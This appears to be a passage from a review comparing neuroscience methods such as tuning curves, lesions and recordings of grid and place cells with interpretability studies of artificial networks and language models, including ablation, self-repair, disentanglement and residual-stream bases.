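They then compared the units with brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. After correction for noise, the average responses of two people's face regions typically had a correlation of 0.98. Even the best-matching network's correlation with the brain region was 0.32 lower. Its face-selective units met the test for selectivity but did not respond to individual photographs as the brain region did. Across networks, for example, the difference between such units' responses to human and animal faces was larger than in the brain region.

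Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed the selective units and used the remaining ones to predict activity in the brain regions. The predictions were barely less accurate, whereas predictions from the selective units alone were much worse. The researchers fitted a new model after each removal, just as Luo and colleagues refitted their decoder after excluding place-like units. Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance for a task. But the study measured how well the units predict brain activity, not how well the network recognises faces without the selective units.

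In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle did test recognition, using networks that learn without category labels. They found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Lesioning one group impaired recognition selectively, and the deficits differed between groups. This is compatible with the brain predictions, because a network can use its face-selective units to recognise faces even if its other units contain enough information to predict a brain region's activity.

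A model published in June 2026 allowed a more thorough test. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, started with an open model that processes images, sound and text, and gave each unit a position on a flat sheet. They trained the model further so that nearby units would respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex do. For this, they added the term

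$$L_{\text{spatial}}=\tfrac12\big(1-\operatorname{corr}(r_{ij},\,d_{ij})\big)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the activations of units $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ measures how close together they are on the sheet. The term is smallest when the closest units are also the most similar. After training, units that preferred faces formed clusters, and so did units that preferred other categories. The model's accuracy on a test that combined images, sound and text was almost unchanged, at 43.8% compared with 43.4% for the original.

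The researchers computed a "face" direction by subtracting the units' average activations for other categories from their average activations for faces. They added this direction to the activations of face-selective units to drive them, and subtracted it to suppress them. When they drove 15% of the units, the model reported a face for nearly every image, whatever it showed. When they suppressed the most selective 10%, the model identified almost no faces, but its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. Suppressing units selective for those other categories had little effect on faces.

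These effects are striking because the units were only mildly selective for faces, which exceeded other categories by 0.36 standard deviations on the researchers' measure. Shifting a whole group of weakly selective units in the same direction can evidently have a large effect on the model's answers.

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that these units are necessary and sufficient for face perception, but suppression does more than switch the units off. Suppose a unit averages 3 for faces and 1 for everything else, so the face direction for that unit is 2. Subtracting it once lowers the response to a face to 1, which is typical of an image without a face. It also lowers the response to a chair to −1, which the unit might never produce normally. The model's continued accuracy on other categories suggests that suppression did little general damage. Adding the face direction recreates part of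 what a real face does to the model. This is good evidence that later layers use the signal, but weaker evidence about where the model computes it. The clusters make the experiment look more like brain stimulation, but they are not essential. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar ablations work in models without a sheet.

### How the rest of the system reacts

An ablation also affects whatever receives the missing signal. This probably explains why Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that zebra finches lose their song after a brain region is suddenly silenced but recover it after the region is permanently damaged. They found a similar pattern for a learned movement in rats. The two finch results suggest opposite answers about whether the song depends on the region. If downstream circuits adjust to the missing input over the following days, the region may normally influence the song without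 being necessary for it.

In language models, compensation can be immediate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads and found that later parts of the models often made up for some of the loss. The amount of compensation varied between prompts, and sometimes the later parts overcorrected.

Some of this "self-repair" is a side effect of rescaling. Before a transformer produces its output, it divides the residual stream by roughly its overall size. Suppose a simplified stream has two numbers, (4, 3), where the first supports the correct answer and one head supplied 2 of the 4. The stream's length is 5, so the rescaled support is 4/5 = 0.8, and the head seems to account for 0.4 of it. Without the head, the stream is (2, 3), its length is about 3.6, and the support is 0.55. Removing the head lowers the support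 by only 0.25, without any backup component taking over, because what remains is divided by a smaller number.

Retraining after the damage gives the network even more opportunity to compensate. Chen and colleagues studied individual weights instead of units in image classifiers. After they removed the largest 10% of weights and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level. Most of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and networks recovered almost fully from losing the other large weights. They treat immediate damage and damage that remains after retraining as separate measures of importance, because a weight can matter a lot by one measure and hardly at all by the other.

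Repeated testing can reveal slow compensation. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration in virtual agents* suggests removing particular cell types from an animal and measuring its path integration over time. If errors rise and then fall, the rest of the brain has probably adjusted. If they never rise, the cells may be irrelevant, or something else may have replaced them too quickly for the experiment to detect.

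The way researchers switch a unit off also matters. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for dogs and 9 for everything else. Setting it to zero removes a large signal that later layers receive for every image, which could disrupt them for reasons unrelated to dogs. Setting it to its average of about 9 removes the information about dogs but leaves that signal in place. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results of patching also depend on how researchers produce the replacement and measure its effect. Replacing one character count with another in Claude 3.5 Haiku avoided part of this problem, because the inserted count was one the model normally represents.

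### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, such as adding a movement to a position, combining parts of a face or passing on a signal. The result of one successful ablation is usually consistent with several roles. For example, suppressing the unit for Barack Obama in a language model could impair the model's recall of facts about him whether the unit stores those facts or helps the model find them elsewhere.

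To identify a role, researchers need an intervention that would have different results under the rival accounts. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that had to remember a planned movement briefly before making it. A region on each side of the brain was active during the delay. Each side might have maintained the plan by itself, with or without the other as a backup, or the two might have depended on each other. Silencing either side would show only that it affects the plan.

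The researchers instead silenced one side briefly and recorded the activity afterwards. It quickly returned to its usual pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay. Either side could therefore maintain the plan, and the intact side could restore it in the silenced one. The researchers could distinguish the accounts only because they recorded this activity as well as the movement.

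The face-selective units need a similar test. They might combine signals about eyes, noses and mouths into a signal for "face", or they might pass on a face signal from an earlier layer. Suppressing them should impair face recognition in both cases. Researchers could distinguish the two by finding the earlier face signal and removing it while leaving the signals for the separate parts intact. The units should then still respond to a face if they combine the parts, but not if they only pass on the earlier signal.

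The units may also mainly make the model more likely to answer "face". In that case, a model with these units suppressed should still tell whether two photographs show the same person, as long as the answer doesn't require the word. If the units supply information about the face itself, the model should do worse on that question too. In both tests, performance on cars and chairs should hardly change. If it falls as much as performance on faces, the intervention has probably caused general damage.

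*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation despite switching reference frames* describes a homing task that could be used to test this for grid cells. A mouse leaves its home base, searches an arena for a lever that often moves, and returns home for food, in light or complete darkness. Suppose researchers could silence only the grid cells, and did so for part of the outward journey in the dark. If the cells add up the mouse's movements, the mouse should head home in the wrong direction even though the cells are active again by then, and the error should grow with the distance it covered while they were silent. If the cells only help it steer on the way back, silencing them on the way out should do little harm. In the light, the mouse could correct itself by looking around, so its errors should be smaller on either account.

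## Where biological and artificial units differ

Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. A researcher can switch off any set of units for half of one prompt with a few lines of code, but nobody can yet silence only a mouse's grid cells for half of one journey. Neurons may be easier to interpret in one respect, however, because biology limits how a neuron can respond.

### Why a neuron might encode one variable

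Neurons can't fire at negative rates, and every spike uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) argues that these two facts together push each neuron towards encoding a single variable.

Suppose that two neurons have to encode $x$ and $y$, which vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the simplest code, one neuron fires at rate $x$ and the other at rate $y$. If energy use is the mean squared activity, each neuron costs 1/3. Now rotate the code by 45°, as with the two place units on a track:

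$$u=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{y-x}{\sqrt2}$$

The rotation doesn't change the total cost, but $v$ can fall as low as $-1/\sqrt2$. A neuron can encode $v$ only if its baseline rate rises by $1/\sqrt2$, and the higher baseline costs energy all the time:

| Code | Cost of one neuron | Cost of the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $u$ and $v$, if negative rates were possible | 7/12 | 1/12 | 2/3 |
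| $u$ and $v+1/\sqrt2$ | 7/12 | 7/12 | 7/6 |

A linear decoder can read $x$ and $y$ from either code, but the mixed code uses 75% more energy. Rotating the code by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90° adds $\tfrac12\sin 2\theta$ to the energy used, so a 15° rotation raises the total from 0.67 to 0.92.

Whittington and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear codes, in which each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of independent variables plus a baseline. If all rates are non-negative and the total variance is fixed, the codes that use the least energy have no neuron that responds to more than one variable. A neuron that mixes variables needs a baseline high enough to keep its rate non-negative when all of them lower it at once, which sometimes happens because the variables are independent.

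In small networks, units specialised in single variables only when training penalised both activity and large weights, and activations were non-negative. Another model had to predict an animal's location and the objects it would meet, and the objects moved between tasks. With rectified (ReLU) units, the model developed separate groups of grid-like units and units that responded at a certain distance and direction from an object. Neuroscientists have found neurons of both kinds in rodents. Without rectification, the units had several irregularly shaped firing fields and did not divide into groups.

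The published proof contained an error, and the corrected paper gives a counterexample that narrows the theorem. A population can split a signal between two neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, instead of raising the baseline. In the example above, splitting $x-\tfrac12$ and $y-\tfrac12$ this way takes four neurons with a total energy use of 1/6. Rotating the two signals before splitting them leaves this total unchanged, so unmixed neurons no longer save energy. On-centre and off-centre cells split brightness signals in much this way, as do the paired Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer. The theorem therefore explains neurons that encode a variable from low to high better than it explains edge detectors.

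### When mixing is cheaper

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that neurons can separate variables that aren't independent. The separation depends more on whether the variables reach their extremes together than on whether they are independent.

If two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1, two separate neurons need a baseline of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A neuron that adds the variables needs a baseline of 2 if both are sometimes −1 at once, which raises the penalty to 4. But if their sum never falls below −1, that neuron needs a baseline of only 1, and mixing has a lower penalty than using separate neurons.

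The researchers tested this in a network with rectified units and penalties on activity and weights. The network received an image with one lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and its position within that region. When the training data included every combination of region and position, each hidden unit encoded only one of the two. Removing the most extreme combinations made the units mix region and position. Removing the combinations along the diagonal did not cause mixing, even though both removals made region and position statistically dependent.

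This could explain why grid cells shifted their firing fields towards rewards in one rodent experiment but not in another. According to Whittington and colleagues, the animals in the first experiment ran along fixed routes between rewards, so their location was closely linked to their progress towards a reward. A neuron's mixed tuning may therefore reflect which situations the animal has experienced, rather than a need to compute something from the combination of variables. Checking which combinations occurred is a useful step before interpreting a mixed tuning curve.

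### Which artificial layers have the same constraints

The rectified units of InceptionV1 can't have negative activations, and engineers often penalise large weights during training. But they seldom penalise activity, so these units have only some of the constraints in the theory. Whittington and Dorrell suggest that because the brain has all of them, it may be a more interpretable network than people often think.

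Many language models don't even have non-negative units. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the gated units in Llama, OLMo, Qwen and other models. Each one calculates two weighted sums of its input, $g$ and $h$, and multiplies them after a nonlinearity:

$$a=\text{Swish}(g)\times h$$

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If $g$ is 3 and $h$ is 2, the activation, $\mathrm{Swish}(g) \times h$, is about 5.7, and if $h$ is −2, it is about −5.7. The unit therefore adds a vector to the residual stream in one context and subtracts the same vector in another. Reversing the signs of both the weights for $h$ and the output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of the activation is arbitrary. A researcher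 who labels the unit after the texts with the highest activations will miss what it does when its activation is negative.

There is even less reason to expect the coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the predictions unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed this by rotating a model with 200 million parameters and finding that its error barely changed.

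In a typical layer of a similar model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. If training chose directions at random, each feature would spread across all the coordinates, and no coordinate would stand out. Elhage and colleagues then trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the extremes disappeared from the stream's coordinates. The researchers suspected that the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the updates to each weight separately. In a later experiment, described in the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, small language models trained with a simpler algorithm had no special coordinates, which supports this explanation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) mentions another possible influence in some models, which multiply each coordinate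 by its own learned factor.

A coordinate's striking tuning curve may be a side effect of training. This is one reason researchers look for directions in the residual stream, as they did when studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, instead of plotting each coordinate.

### Noise and spike timing

A tuning curve shows a neuron's average response, but an animal has to act on a single trial. Butts and Goldman's average V1 neuron fires 39 spikes for its best orientation and 32 for stripes turned 15° away. With Poisson variation, it will fire less for the best orientation than for the tilted stripes in about one of every five pairs of trials, so other neurons must help the animal tell the two apart. In most artificial networks, a unit that outputs 0.39 for one image and 0.32 for another does so every time, and later layers can rely on the difference.

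Small details of a tuning curve deserve more attention in an artificial network than in a brain. Neuroscientists have good reason to ignore a small bump that doesn't repeat across trials. In a network, every bump repeats, and even a tiny one can affect the output if later weights amplify it. For example, InceptionV1's curve detectors respond erratically to barely visible changes in a drawing, and this can't be measurement noise. Researchers still need statistics to judge whether a pattern holds for images they haven't tested, but not to learn how a unit responds to a particular image.

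Spike counts also leave out timing. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes for each of two sounds, in a burst for one and evenly spaced for the other. A tuning curve based on counts would be flat, even though another neuron could use the timing to distinguish the sounds. A unit in a convolutional network has no equivalent of spike timing, because its activation is a single number. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that neurons sometimes compute with spike timing, but guess that it usually has little influence on which algorithm a brain uses. They make the same guess about several other details that artificial units lack, such as the branching dendrites where neurons receive input.

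### Excitatory and inhibitory cells

Most neurons either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit all of them, depending on which chemical they release. Neuroscientists call this Dale's law. Artificial units don't follow it. In InceptionV1, for example, the same small-curve unit excites some curve detectors and inhibits others. In the cortex, the inhibition would have to come from a separate inhibitory neuron.

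An experimenter who knows a neuron's type knows whether it raises or lowers the activity of its targets, even without knowing what they are. Cell type can also indicate a neuron's effect on behavior. In a group of structures deep in the brain, for example, neurons with one kind of dopamine receptor tend to promote actions, while neurons with another kind tend to suppress them. Experimenters can use such genetic differences to silence one type and spare the others. In an artificial network, all the units in a layer usually follow the same formula, so a unit's "type" is only a category that researchers assign based on its responses or weights.

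A neuron's location is informative too. Long connections use space and energy, and Whittington and Dorrell give the pressure to keep them short as one reason similar neurons cluster together. V1's orientation columns are an example. In an ordinary artificial network, unit 379 needn't resemble unit 380, because the numbering is arbitrary.

### One detector in many places

InceptionV1 applies each of its ten curve detectors, with the same weights, at all 784 points of a 28 × 28 grid. The cortex can't copy weights from one place to another, so it has to develop separate neurons for different parts of the visual field.

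A tuning curve measured at one point in the image therefore applies to every copy of the detector, except near the edges, where part of its input is missing. In V1, each neuron has to be measured separately. The copying also makes it hard to compare how common a response is in the two systems. Ten of the 480 detectors in that layer, or about 2%, respond to curves, but this counts each detector once. Hubel and Wiesel's count of 233 simple cells included neurons from different parts of the visual field, many of which may have been near-duplicates.

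Shared weights also make invariance to position less impressive. A convolutional network recognises a curve in any corner of an image largely because its designers built it to apply the same weights across the image. Transformers similarly use the same feed-forward units for every token, which at least partly explains why the unit for Barack Obama responds to his name in different parts of a text. Researchers therefore learn more about what the unit represents by testing misspellings or other scripts.

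### Learning, context and drift

InceptionV1's units respond only to the current image. Cortical neurons also receive signals from their neighbours and from later areas, and their responses can change with what the animal has just seen and how alert it is. A tuning curve averages over these influences. The grid cells that Clark and Nolan recorded switched between two modes within a session, so a single map of the whole session would have blended two firing patterns. Recurrent networks and language models also depend on earlier inputs, but researchers can replay the same inputs and change just one.

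Brains keep learning while experimenters study them, and repeated exposure to a stimulus can itself change how neurons respond. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) compares evolution to pre-training that gives animals some abilities from birth, such as detecting threats. A newborn animal is therefore a poor equivalent of an untrained network. Evolution may have shaped the tuning of a neuron that is selective at birth, whereas selectivity in an untrained network can only come from the architecture, the inputs and the random weights.

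Tuning can also change while the task stays the same. *Long-Term Dynamics of CA1 Hippocampal Place Codes* (Ziv et al., 2013) used calcium imaging to follow thousands of hippocampal neurons over several weeks while mice repeatedly explored a familiar environment. A different subset of neurons represented the environment each day, and any two days' subsets shared only about 15–25% of their neurons. The shared neurons kept the same place fields, and there were enough of them to preserve an accurate representation of location. Neuroscientists call such gradual changes representational drift, as distinct from remapping, which happens when the environment changes. Some neurons that seemed to drop out may have been firing too weakly for the microscope to detect, but this is unlikely to fully explain such a large turnover.

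The description "this neuron responds to the north end of the track" may be true of a place cell on Monday and false on Friday, while the animal still knows its way around. The neurons that receive input from place cells must either rely on the stable ones or adjust as the others change. In a frozen model, a label that is accurate for a unit stays accurate. The weights in later layers are also fixed, after training adjusted them to that unit's responses. If developers train the model further, they change its weights, and researchers need to check the labels again.

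### Moving through a room and reading a text

Because a rat chooses its own path, experimenters have only limited control over how its location, speed, head direction and expected reward vary together. With a language model, a researcher can write two passages that differ only in line width. A model generating text influences its own later input, but researchers can instead give it any passage they like.

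Animals also sense their own movement imprecisely, so errors in their estimate of position build up with each step, and they need landmarks to correct it. The tokens in a text, by contrast, have exact lengths, so the errors in Haiku's estimate of the character count come from how the model computes it. Some features of grid cells may exist to limit accumulated error, and the line-break task wouldn't require them.

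### What full access solves

*Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) describes artificial networks as fully observable and fully malleable. Researchers can record every activation, read every weight, repeat any input exactly and change any part. They can also retrain the network from scratch with different data or random seeds, as Schaeffer and colleagues did more than 11,000 times.

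Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, so they avoid the sampling bias that affected studies of V1, where some neurons were harder to record than others. They can still introduce bias if they choose to write about the units that are easiest to understand, so they need to report how many units they examined and how many they couldn't explain.

Every connection in an artificial network is also known. Gerstner and Schütze used this to compare what each unit in 12 language models detects with what it writes to the residual stream. Two units with identical tuning curves might both be active when "review" is a likely next word, but one might strengthen that prediction while the other weakens it. The researchers could distinguish such units using only their weights, without running the models on any text. To distinguish two neurons with identical tuning curves, a neuroscientist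 would have to find out which cells each one connects to, and how. In all 12 models, units in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen what they detected, while units in the later layers tended more towards removing it.

Interventions on artificial networks can also be much more precise. As He and colleagues point out, replacing the brain's internal representation of one input with that of another is often technically impossible, while interpretability researchers routinely do the equivalent in networks. A successful swap shows that the representation is sufficient to change the behaviour, though the network might produce the same behaviour without it. Researchers still can't try every possible intervention. Removing every possible pair of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units would take about 50 million experiments.

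Even with a complete record of a unit's activations, researchers still have to decide which variables to test. They might test for cats and not think to test for whiskers. Choosing what to examine may also be harder in a network than in a brain. A neuron is a separate cell, and the limits on its firing give some reason to expect its tuning to be meaningful, but in a residual stream researchers have to choose among infinitely many directions.

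Researchers have mapped all of the few hundred neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but He and colleagues note that the map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. An artificial network's weights are more informative than such a map because they include the exact strength of every connection and allow researchers to run the whole network. But a component may do different jobs in different tasks, so researchers who have studied only one task can mistake the job it does there for its whole function.
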